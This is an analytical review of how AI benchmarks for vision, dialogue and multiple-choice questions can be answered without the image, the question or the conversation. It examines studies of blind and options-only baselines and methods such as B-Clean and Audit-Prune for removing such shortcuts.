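In embodied question answering, a program gets a question such as "What color is the car?" and has to move an agent through a simulated house until it can see the answer. Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tried answering without entering the house. Their simplest method looked up the same question in the training set, or the most similar one, and gave its most common answer. It scored 48.5%, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer overall. The best exploring agent scored 53.6%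 when it started 10 steps from the object, but 44.3% when it started 50 steps away.

Visual priming can't explain this, because a program wrote the questions from templates. It happened because the same questions kept coming up with the same answers. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set. The designers had removed questions with very predictable answers, but *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) points out that half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were still "grey".

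*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) objects that a blind baseline cannot navigate to the object, and that the agents' much better navigation makes their answers more credible. But an agent can reach the bathtub and still guess "grey" from the question alone. A better test is whether a model answers more accurately when given the views from an ideal route. Thomason and colleagues ran this test, and the score rose from 48.8% with the question alone to 64.0% with the views. The right images therefore helped the model, although the exploring agents had gained little from theirs.

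Thomason and colleagues also tested IQUAD V1, a similar dataset whose designers had randomised the contents of the rooms. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as the majority baseline, while the full model scored 88.3%. Randomising gave a much cleaner result than pairing photos did in VQA v2, but it requires a simulator in which the designers can put anything anywhere.

They recommend that researchers report scores with only the language and with only the images. Some benchmark builders now include such checks. *SAW-Bench* (2026) includes a baseline given no images or video, and *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that recent models score 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it.

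### Dialogue without the picture or the conversation

The people who wrote questions for Visual Dialog could not see the photo, but models could still answer many of the questions without it. A system has to rank 100 candidate answers to each question. One of Das and colleagues' models ranked the human answer first for 41.2% of questions when it was given only the question, and for 43.8% when it was also given the photo and the earlier conversation.

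Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, used a simple statistical method that matches questions to answers and takes about two seconds to train. Without the photo or the conversation, it ranked the human answer 16.2 on average. Among models that compose answers word by word, the best of the original ones averaged 16.8, and the best by then averaged 14.2.

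In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) pointed out that the simple method did much worse on other measures. It put the human answer first for only 16.8% of questions, compared with about 42% for the original models. An average rank can hide such a difference, because a system that ranks the right answer 1st, 1st, 1st and 61st has the same average rank, 16, as one that ranks it 16th every time.

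Das and colleagues are right that the simple method was not close to the best systems overall, but they also cite their own question-only results, which support the broader criticism better than the average rank does. Massiceti and colleagues also complained that many of the 100 candidate answers were acceptable. When the human answer to "Does she have long hair?" was "No", their method ranked it 41st, behind "No, it is short hair". For a newer version of the dataset, the organisers had already asked four people to judge every candidate in the test set, which addresses this problem but not how useful the question is on its own.

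The earlier conversation matters even less than the task's design suggests. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, found that only a small part of the data requires it, which they attribute to how workers produced the dialogues. They published a harder subset of questions for testing whether models use the conversation.

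## Image questions answered by pretrained models without the image

The question-only networks in the early VQA studies learned only from the dataset's own training questions. Current models are pretrained on a large part of the public internet and can often answer without training on a benchmark's own questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from three benchmarks, and leading models from 2025 still answered 32–50% of the questions correctly, compared with 20–25% expected from guessing.

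### What a pretrained model brings to the test

Some questions need only general knowledge. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) show an item that asks how many layers the earth has. Models could still answer it after the researchers replaced its picture with a diagram of a brain. An item that doesn't need its picture is a flaw in a test of vision, but it isn't an annotation artifact.

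Pretrained models can also use cues that only a specialist would notice. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions about gallbladder surgery that a program had generated from lists of the instruments, organs and actions in each video frame. One question was "What action is the bipolar performing?" Surgeons mostly use bipolar forceps to seal blood vessels, so the instrument's name suggests the answer. Shin and colleagues wrote a second version of each such question that identified the instrument in another way, such as with a red box or as the tool in the operator's right hand. Five models trained on the original questions scored 3.7 to 8.0 points lower on the combined test when it used the new versions. Unfamiliar wording might explain some of that loss. But removing the images hardly lowered the models' scores on the original questions about actions and their targets,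 so the models must have relied mostly on the wording to answer them.

A pretrained model may also have seen the test during training. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the instructions raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-Pro without the images on two medical and biological tests. The model may have memorised items, or only learned what such items are usually like. Knowledge, cues and memory all contribute to a score obtained without the images, and their effects can't be separated from the score alone.

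### Who wrote the questions

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, most of which use questions written by people. Clinicians wrote the questions about radiology images in VQA-RAD, exam writers wrote those in the medical test MedXpertQA-MM, and annotators wrote those in two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU.

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a set of college-level problems from exams and textbooks. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) describes how its builders gave each MMMU question, without the image, to four language models ten times each. They dropped a question if at least three models were right more than five times. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, because the remaining options still contained hints. Asadi and colleagues used a four-option version, so their results don't test the increase to ten options.

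For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) asked 12 biologists to write questions and detailed answers about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question. A language model then turned these into multiple-choice items. In the first version, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images, even though most of the questions clearly called for them. General knowledge of biology was enough to rule out many of the wrong options, and others were vaguer than the right one. Burgess and colleagues had a second program rewrite the items to remove such shortcuts. Scores without the images fell a lot, but they are still well above chance on the final version.

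### How much accuracy the models kept

Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

These percentages give the models credit for guessing. VQA-RAD's questions are all yes/no in this test, so a model that scored 75% with the images and flipped a coin without them would appear to keep two thirds of its accuracy. Subtracting the chance score from both figures gives a fairer measure. The calculation is possible for three benchmarks and three of the models, using counts that Asadi and colleagues report:

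| Benchmark (chance) | Model | Without images | With images | Kept | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
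| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

So the models kept between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without the images. That is a serious weakness in tests of vision, but smaller than "70–80%" suggests. Asadi and colleagues also write that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images in every case they tested, but by their own counts the gain was larger for Gemini-3-Pro on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

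### Assuming an image and being told to guess

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for cases where a model describes an image it was not given. They sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to base statements on the visual evidence, an instruction common in benchmark tests, most models described the missing images 90–100% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical detail that fit its answer. A detailed explanation is therefore not evidence that a model used the image.

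The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 without images under two sets of instructions: the usual ones, and a version adding that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. The added text lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if an image were present can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they tried only one model and one wording, and a request to guess might simply make a model put less effort into its answer. Either way, benchmark builders who screen their questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some that it could answer without the image.

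Ordinary training gives models little reason to behave differently, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it considered the right answer. For answer *A*, question *Q* and image *V*, the most that looking at the image can reduce the average penalty is

$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

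The first term on the right is the conditional entropy from the VQA example, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image is also known. In that example, 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes". The first term is therefore only 0.14 bits, and a model could gain at most that much information per question by using the image. Training data also rarely include questions with a missing or wrong image, so a model has little chance to learn to point out the problem.

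Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with refusals as the correct response. Across ten base models, this and a related training step cut the share of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Some models also refused valid images, one of them in up to a quarter of cases. Such training would lower a model's blind accuracy on every benchmark, even if the questions stayed the same. A low blind score is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark unless the model tried to answer.

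### A text-only model beats radiology residents

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote them from radiologists' reports. The researchers did not show it the X-rays because they wanted to avoid questions about hallucinated details. More than a third of the questions test whether a finding is absent.

Radiologists checked samples of the questions. An early check of 120 found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, which led to changes in the instructions. A later study of 300 found only two errors, and in another sample of 200, one question did not match its X-ray. Individually, the finished questions therefore seem mostly sound, but patterns across them could still give away answers, as in SNLI.

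Asadi and colleagues trained a partial-input baseline on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images. On held-out questions it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat the human readers by more than ten points on average. The readers were three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, who had answered questions on 200 cases for Pal and colleagues. The best of them scored 77.3%.

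Qwen2.5-3B is unlikely to have memorised the test items, since it came out about nine months before ReXVQA. The model must have learned regularities from the training questions, but Asadi and colleagues don't identify them. They may include medical facts, such as which findings are common, and patterns in how GPT-4o wrote the right and wrong options.

The small model's higher score doesn't show that it knows more radiology than the residents, because it had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and there is no sign that they had any such practice. Pal and colleagues reported that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 83.8% on the residents' cases with the X-rays, and described this as AI surpassing expert readers. But since the small model beat the residents without any X-rays, MedGemma's score is not good evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do.

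### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean. Researchers first test every model in the comparison without the images. They then delete each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Researchers can also train a text-only model to find more questions to delete, but Asadi and colleagues skipped this step. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the procedure deleted about three quarters of each benchmark.

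Much of that could be luck. A random guesser gets a question with *m* options wrong with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the share of questions that at least one of *n* independent guessers gets right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}$$

For three guessers, this is 58% with four options and 49% with five.

| Benchmark | Options | Questions | Left after B-Clean | Removed | Removed by three random guessers |
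|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the questions are flawed. Suppose at least one model could work out some share of the answers from the text, and all three guessed at random on the rest. To match the actual removals, that share would have to be about 41% for MMMU-Pro, 50% for MedXpertQA-MM and 55% for MicroVQA. These are rough estimates, because real models don't guess at random and often favour the same option. The removed share also grows with every model added to the comparison, and ten random guessers would remove 94% of a four-option test.

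The three models' correct answers on MicroVQA overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance. Together the models covered 77% of the questions, compared with the 79% expected if their successes had been completely unrelated. If the text revealed the answers to one fixed set of questions, the models should have been right on the same ones much more often. Many questions probably just give a model without the image somewhat better odds, whereas B-Clean treats each one as either compromised or clean.

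B-Clean changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, in both cases by swapping second and third place. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a lead of about five questions. On the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by about ten questions, after trailing by 0.4 points on the full test. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

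Scores on cleaned benchmarks are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is probably because a model often gives the same answer with the image as without it, and B-Clean keeps only the questions where the answer without the image was wrong. B-Clean also tends to keep questions whose gold answer is wrong, since a sensible guess doesn't match it. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

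A less drastic filter averages many attempts. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran five models eight times each on only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They removed a question only if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Lucky guesses affect this filter much less. Even if each model repeated one random guess all eight times, average accuracy would exceed 50% on only about 10% of four-option questions, whereas at least one of the five models would be right on 76%.

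This filter removed 40.7% of the questions. Two more filters removed questions that were too easy or defective, leaving 7,262. Scores for 27 models fell by 20.3% on average, but the models' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and filtered sets.

### Why blind scores range from 1% to 67%

Other measurements of blind accuracy vary widely. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions for each. They tested six small open models on the original and new questions without the images. The table lists their results alongside those of Yuan and colleagues, Asadi and colleagues, and *HumanVQA*, which covers ten benchmarks.

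| Questions | Who wrote them | Answer format | Guessing | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | People | Options | About 25% | 66.7% |
| MMMU | People, for exams and textbooks | Mostly options | About 25% | 51.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | As MMMU, then filtered | 4 options | 25% | 45–50% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | People, for medical exams | 5 options | 20% | 38–49% |
| MicroVQA | Biologists; a model wrote the options | 5 options | 20% | 32–45% |
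| Ten benchmarks in HumanVQA | Mixed | 2 options | 50% | 49–60% |
| 540 images, original questions | Mixed | Free answer | Near 0% | 5–9% |
| 540 images, new questions | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Free answer | Near 0% | 1–9% |

The answer format explains much of the range in blind scores. Every HumanVQA item was cut to two options, so a blind score of 60% is only ten points above chance, while AI2D's 66.7% is about 42 points above its chance level of 25%. Singla and colleagues gave the models no options. Their 21 sources include AI2D, but the original questions were about as hard to answer blind as the new model-written ones, so having a model write image-dependent questions can't be the main reason for the low scores.

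A benchmark's subject matter also affects how many of its questions models can answer without the image. MMMU and AI2D cover science and other school or college subjects, where a model may be able to answer from its training text. HumanVQA draws on tests of spatial relations, negation, small details in large photos and similar topics. General knowledge is little help in determining which of two objects is on the left in a particular picture. Yuan and colleagues' filters kept only 15.7% of the questions in MMMU but 96% of those in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. ZeroBench's difficulty also contributed to its higher figure, since one of the filters removed easy questions.

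The lowest scores might look less favorable if Singla and colleagues had run blind tests on the large commercial models, which store more knowledge. They did not, partly because of the cost. The small models could still answer many of the original questions when given the images, scoring 40–69%, so the images clearly helped. Writing questions from the image alone also had a drawback, because human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini-2.5-Pro supplied for those questions.

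### Questions that a model can skip

Removing text cues can leave a benchmark that models can answer without reading the question. Madaan and colleagues tested 23 benchmarks under four conditions: with the original image and question, with the image swapped for one from another item, with the question swapped, and with both swapped. They swapped images instead of using blank ones because a blank image is unlike a model's normal input. For the main results, they took a majority vote among three open models from 2024.

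Each image kept its original answer options when its question was swapped for another. In one example, the picture shows two creatures, and the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. The new question is where the giraffe is, but the models still choose "symbiotic", the correct answer to the original question.

*MMBench* (2023) describes giving its questions to three language models without the images and checking by hand any that all three answered correctly. This screening seems to have worked against text cues. On the Chinese version, Madaan and colleagues measured 34% accuracy when only the text was right and 28% when both text and image were swapped. But accuracy was 70% with the right image and options and the wrong question, compared with 80% for complete items. Qwen3-VL, a newer model from late 2025, scored 75% without the right question and 88% with it. MMMU-Pro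 also has image-only cues, though weaker ones.

A model that answers this way must at least use the image. The wrong options probably often describe things that don't fit the image, so recognising what is in it is enough to answer. The benchmark then doesn't test whether the model can find the particular thing the question asks about.

Madaan and colleagues say that efforts to remove text cues introduced image-only cues. Their results don't quite show that, because they didn't measure the same benchmarks before and after filtering. The image-only cues may have already been there, and builders who checked only for text cues would have missed them.

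Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both the image and the question. Two of them, POPE and MME, ask yes/no questions and include both "yes" and "no" questions about the same image, so a model can't rely on the image alone. VQA v2's balanced pairs did the reverse, keeping the question and changing the image. On POPE, the models scored 90% on complete items, 56% with only the right question and 50% with only the right image. A third benchmark, built from the COCO photo collection, also looked sound overall, but on its questions about where objects are relative to each other, the models scored 54% with the wrong photo, compared with 32% when the question was wrong too.

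## Multiple-choice options: how the right answer stands out from the wrong ones

A multiple-choice item has one right answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. If the distractors look different from the right answer, a model can choose well without reading the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model on only the answer options from HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense. The model picked the right option 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

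### Why distractors look different

The writer of an item usually starts with a question and its right answer, then invents distractors. The right answer has to be accurate, so the writer may add detail or qualify it, while a distractor only has to be wrong and tempting. Work on the Story Cloze Test showed that different writing tasks like these produce different styles even when the same person does both.

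Distractors also tend to be variations on the right answer. If the answer is "a red square", a writer in a hurry might add "a red circle", "a red triangle" and "a blue square". Three of the four options are red and two are squares, so someone who combines the most common color and shape gets "a red square" without reading the question.

Sometimes people write the right option and a language model writes some or all of the wrong ones. In HellaSwag, the system reads the start of a description and picks the most sensible of four continuations. People wrote the right continuations, and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which the builders then filtered with a classifier. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, has four options per question. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten, because its builders used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options. A model that can recognise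 machine-written text can therefore narrow down the options.

### Faults that examiners already look for

Teachers and exam boards have long had rules against such giveaways. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built an automatic check from 19 of these rules, which they took from a 2006 study of nursing exams. Several concern clues to the answer. The first two examples below come from MMLU-Pro items that Chandak and colleagues printed, and the others come from the BenchMarker rubric.

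| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unequal length | The right option lists six parts of a cell, and the other nine list three each |
| Odd one out | The right option is "0", and the other nine are numbers followed by "J/K" |
| Shared elements | "A plethora of snow" is right, beside "an abundance of fire" and "absolutely zero snow outside" |
| Absolute terms | "Nothing will happen" appears as a distractor |
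| Impossible distractor | A question about a probability offers 1.5 |
| Repeated words | "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?" has the answer "leave work" |
| Logical clue | "Who has blood and parents?" offers one person, two kinds of blood vessel and two places |

The last three faults help only a model that is given the question, so a test of choices-only accuracy, which gives the model only the options, would miss them.

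BenchMarker checks each rule by giving a language model a separate prompt that contains a definition, three faulty items and three sound ones. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 82% of judgements about benchmark items. Always answering "no fault" would have agreed on 74%, so the model's performance is only moderately good and the rates BenchMarker reports are rough.

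The researchers ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven benchmarks, more than 90% of items seemed to break at least two rules. HellaSwag items broke about eight rules on average. Items from real exams had far fewer faults than items written by crowd workers or generated by programs.

Most of these faults probably don't help models, though. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 84% on the rest, and many of the most common faults, such as unclear wording, make a question harder to understand. MMLU-Pro shows how a fault can lower scores without making a test better. In MMLU-Pro, 17% of items had an implausible distractor, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% had more than one right answer, compared with 10%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The gold answer is "zero", but a machine-written distractor, "does not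 change", is also correct.

### Answering from a few examples

Earlier partial-input baselines had learned a dataset's patterns by training on thousands of items. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that language models could do the same from a few-shot prompt, without further training. Their prompts contained between 5 and 25 solved examples, each with only the options and the letter of the right one.

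Four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) were tested on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

T5, an older and smaller model, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag when trained on the options alone, but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. HellaSwag's options must therefore contain strong patterns that a model can learn from the dataset itself. On ARC, the larger models probably relied more on knowledge from pretraining, although T5 may just have been too weak to find ARC's patterns.

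### Memory, single options or the missing question?

Balepur and colleagues (2024) then tested three explanations for these scores.

The first possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test. To check this, the researchers showed them the question but made the options useless by printing the right answer four times, leaving the options blank or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well. The models beat the majority baseline just once, and barely, so it is unlikely that they had memorised the letters. However, a model that remembered the *text* of the right answer would also have failed, since knowing the text would not help it choose between four identical options.

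The second explanation was that the models had a sense of which options look right by themselves, without comparing them. To test this, the researchers showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was true or false. They converted the replies into a score for each item:

- If the model accepted *k* options and the right one was among them, it got 1/*k*.
- If it accepted only wrong options, it got 0.
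- If it rejected all four, it got 1/4, as for a guess.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw the options one at a time than when they saw them all together. Balepur and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were comparing options, for example by noticing that three numbers were odd and one was even. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 also did better with all the options, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one at a time.

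The scoring rule may exaggerate the benefit of comparison. Accepting or rejecting each option discards the model's confidence, much as labelling story endings separately did for the classifier in the Story Cloze Test. Suppose a model scores each option's plausibility without looking at the others, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, with the average for right answers one standard deviation higher. If the model picks the highest-scoring option, it gets 55% of four-option items right. If it uses the same scores to accept every option above the midpoint between the two averages, it gets only 46% under the rule above. So the experiment shows that yes/no judgements can't account for the models' results, but not that the models used relations between options.

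The third explanation was that the models worked out the missing question from the options. To check this, each model had to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy was about the same as with the options alone, and in 11 of 12 cases it was higher than with a random question from the test. The models also tended to get the same items right with their own question as with the options alone, though the overlap was only moderate.

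The researchers read 50 of the questions that Llama 2 had written for ARC items it then got right. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. None of the matches were word for word, so the model probably wasn't recalling them. In another sample of 100, a person with internet access answered Llama 2's questions. The person always chose the right option when the question matched the original. When it didn't match but had an answer among the options, the person was right 29.3% of the time, just above chance. The person's overall score was about 45%, as 28 questions matched, 57 didn't match and 15 had no answer among the options.

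Inferring the question can therefore account for part of the choices-only accuracy on ARC, but probably not all of it. This means the score can reflect both real knowledge and shortcuts. Given the options "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a model might use real knowledge to infer that the question is about recycling, or it might pick the soda can only because it is the one drink.

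BenchMarker uses this distinction to count shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only an item's options, from which they choose an answer and guess the question. If the models answer correctly but the guessed question doesn't match the original, BenchMarker counts the item as having a shortcut. The models answered 83% of TruthfulQA's items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of the items had a shortcut by this measure.

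That correction probably goes too far. TruthfulQA's answers often name their subject, as in "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", so a strong model can easily guess the question. But a model that can guess the question may still have chosen the answer by its style.

### True answers that begin with "No"

The style of TruthfulQA's answer options can give away the correct one. Each question originally had several wrong answers, and Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out often found the correct answer. The designers responded with the current version, which has two answers per question. Neither can be the odd one out, but they can still differ in style.

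Namjoo and colleagues, who got 68.9% accuracy on this version from six surface features, described each of its 1,580 answers by:

- whether it opens with a negation;
- how many negation words it contains;
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably";
- its length in words;
- the average length of its words;
- the share of its words that are different from one another.

A logistic regression classifier judged each answer separately. It was trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest, and this was repeated so that every answer was tested once.

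A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. True answers are also slightly longer, averaging 9.4 words against 8.6. If the openings of the two answers were independent, only the true answer would open with a negation in 23.5% of pairs, and only the false one in 4.5%. Someone who picked the answer that opens with a negation in those pairs, and guessed in the remaining 72%, would be right about 60% of the time.

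To test whether a system trained on TruthfulQA would learn this style instead of how to recognise the truth, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions with the style reversed. The false answers open with a negation, hedge and run longer, while the true ones are short, plain statements. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below chance. Some of the false answers are strangely worded (one starts "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards"), which could also have lowered its accuracy. But in the next experiment, changing the training data made a large difference on the same questions.

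### Removing the most revealing pairs

The researchers' remedy, Audit-Prune, deletes pairs of answers until the six features are almost useless:

1. For each pair, measure how far the true and false answers differ on each feature, in standard deviations.
2. Ignore any difference that runs against the general pattern. Multiply the others by the size of the weight that the classifier gives the feature, and add them up.
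3. Delete the pair with the highest total, retrain the classifier and repeat until the classifier does little better than chance.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that don't push the classifier's performance above the limit again.

In symbols, the total for pair *i* is

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

where β<sub>f</sub> is the weight of feature *f*, Δz<sub>i,f</sub> is the difference within the pair and the bar marks the average difference across the dataset. The last factor is 1 when the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the negation count has a weight of 0.8 and length has a weight of 0.1. A true answer with a negation count 1.5 standard deviations higher than its partner's contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If it is also shorter than its partner,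 the length difference adds nothing, because true answers are usually longer.

The researchers measured the classifier's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random true answer higher than a random false one. They set the upper limit for the AUC at 0.53. Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. Retraining after each deletion was essential to reach the limit, because the AUC never fell below 0.583 when the researchers deleted pairs in a fixed order.

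The Llama-based classifier scored 45.0% on the questions with reversed style after training on the 476 cleaned pairs, and averaged 24.2% after training on 476 random pairs. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain, and none changed reliably on 131 ordinary questions.

The cleaned test ranks models in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915 across 14 open models. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaning may have changed the order slightly, or the difference may be due to chance.

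Audit-Prune also changed what the test covers. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the largest category, "Misconceptions", but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. It probably removed so many superstition pairs because the true answer is so often that nothing will happen. A low AUC shows only that these six features no longer identify the right answer. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 83% on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, presumably by combining other cues with knowledge of the facts.

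### The same six features elsewhere

Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because some of the datasets have many more wrong options than right ones. For example, OpenBookQA has four options per question, so a classifier that labeled every option wrong would be 75% accurate, the same as the classifier they tested.

| Benchmark | Text the classifier saw | AUC |
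|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True and false answers | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Claims | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Options | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Options | 0.509 |

In the two worst cases, a language model wrote the wrong answers. HaluEval QA tests whether a system can recognise hallucinations (false statements that a model has made up). Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so a system can do very well by rejecting long answers. Without the features related to length, the AUC drops to 0.544. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, so the problem has spread. MedHallu's right and wrong answers also differ in length, but length alone gives an AUC of only 0.710.

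The low figures are less informative because the six features, chosen with TruthfulQA in mind, miss giveaway words like "sleeping". SNLI gets only 0.591, although Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis-only model reached 0.85. PIQA's 0.509 therefore rules out only simple differences in length, hedging and negation.

### What a model can learn from the options

To look for any pattern that distinguishes right options from wrong ones, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set if there was one, and otherwise trained it on half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

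| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, two answers | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro, without image or question | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on the original, but a trained model still scored slightly higher on GoldenSwag. Testing models without training them can therefore miss patterns that training reveals. On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen model scored 23% before training and 41% after.

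The trained model may have learned to recognise and ignore the machine-written distractors in MMLU-Pro. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 39% on MMLU, which has four, even though guessing should be much harder with ten. If the model could rule out the six extra options, it would be choosing among four, as on MMLU, and should score about the same. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two tests don't contain exactly the same questions.

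### Dropping the options

Chandak and colleagues propose avoiding distractor cues altogether with answer matching. The model being tested is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model is then given the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the response means the same as the reference. Paraphrases and extra detail are accepted, and numbers must be within 1% of the reference. Because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, its task is easier than that of the usual "LLM judge", which has to decide whether a response is correct without a reference.

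To compare ways of marking, they used Scott's π, which measures how much two markings agree beyond chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the share of responses on which the two markings agree, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. For example, if half of the responses pass under each marking, chance agreement is 50%, and actual agreement of 63% gives a π of only 0.26.

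The first comparison used hard problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well other ways of grading one model's answers agreed with that program.

| Way of marking | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
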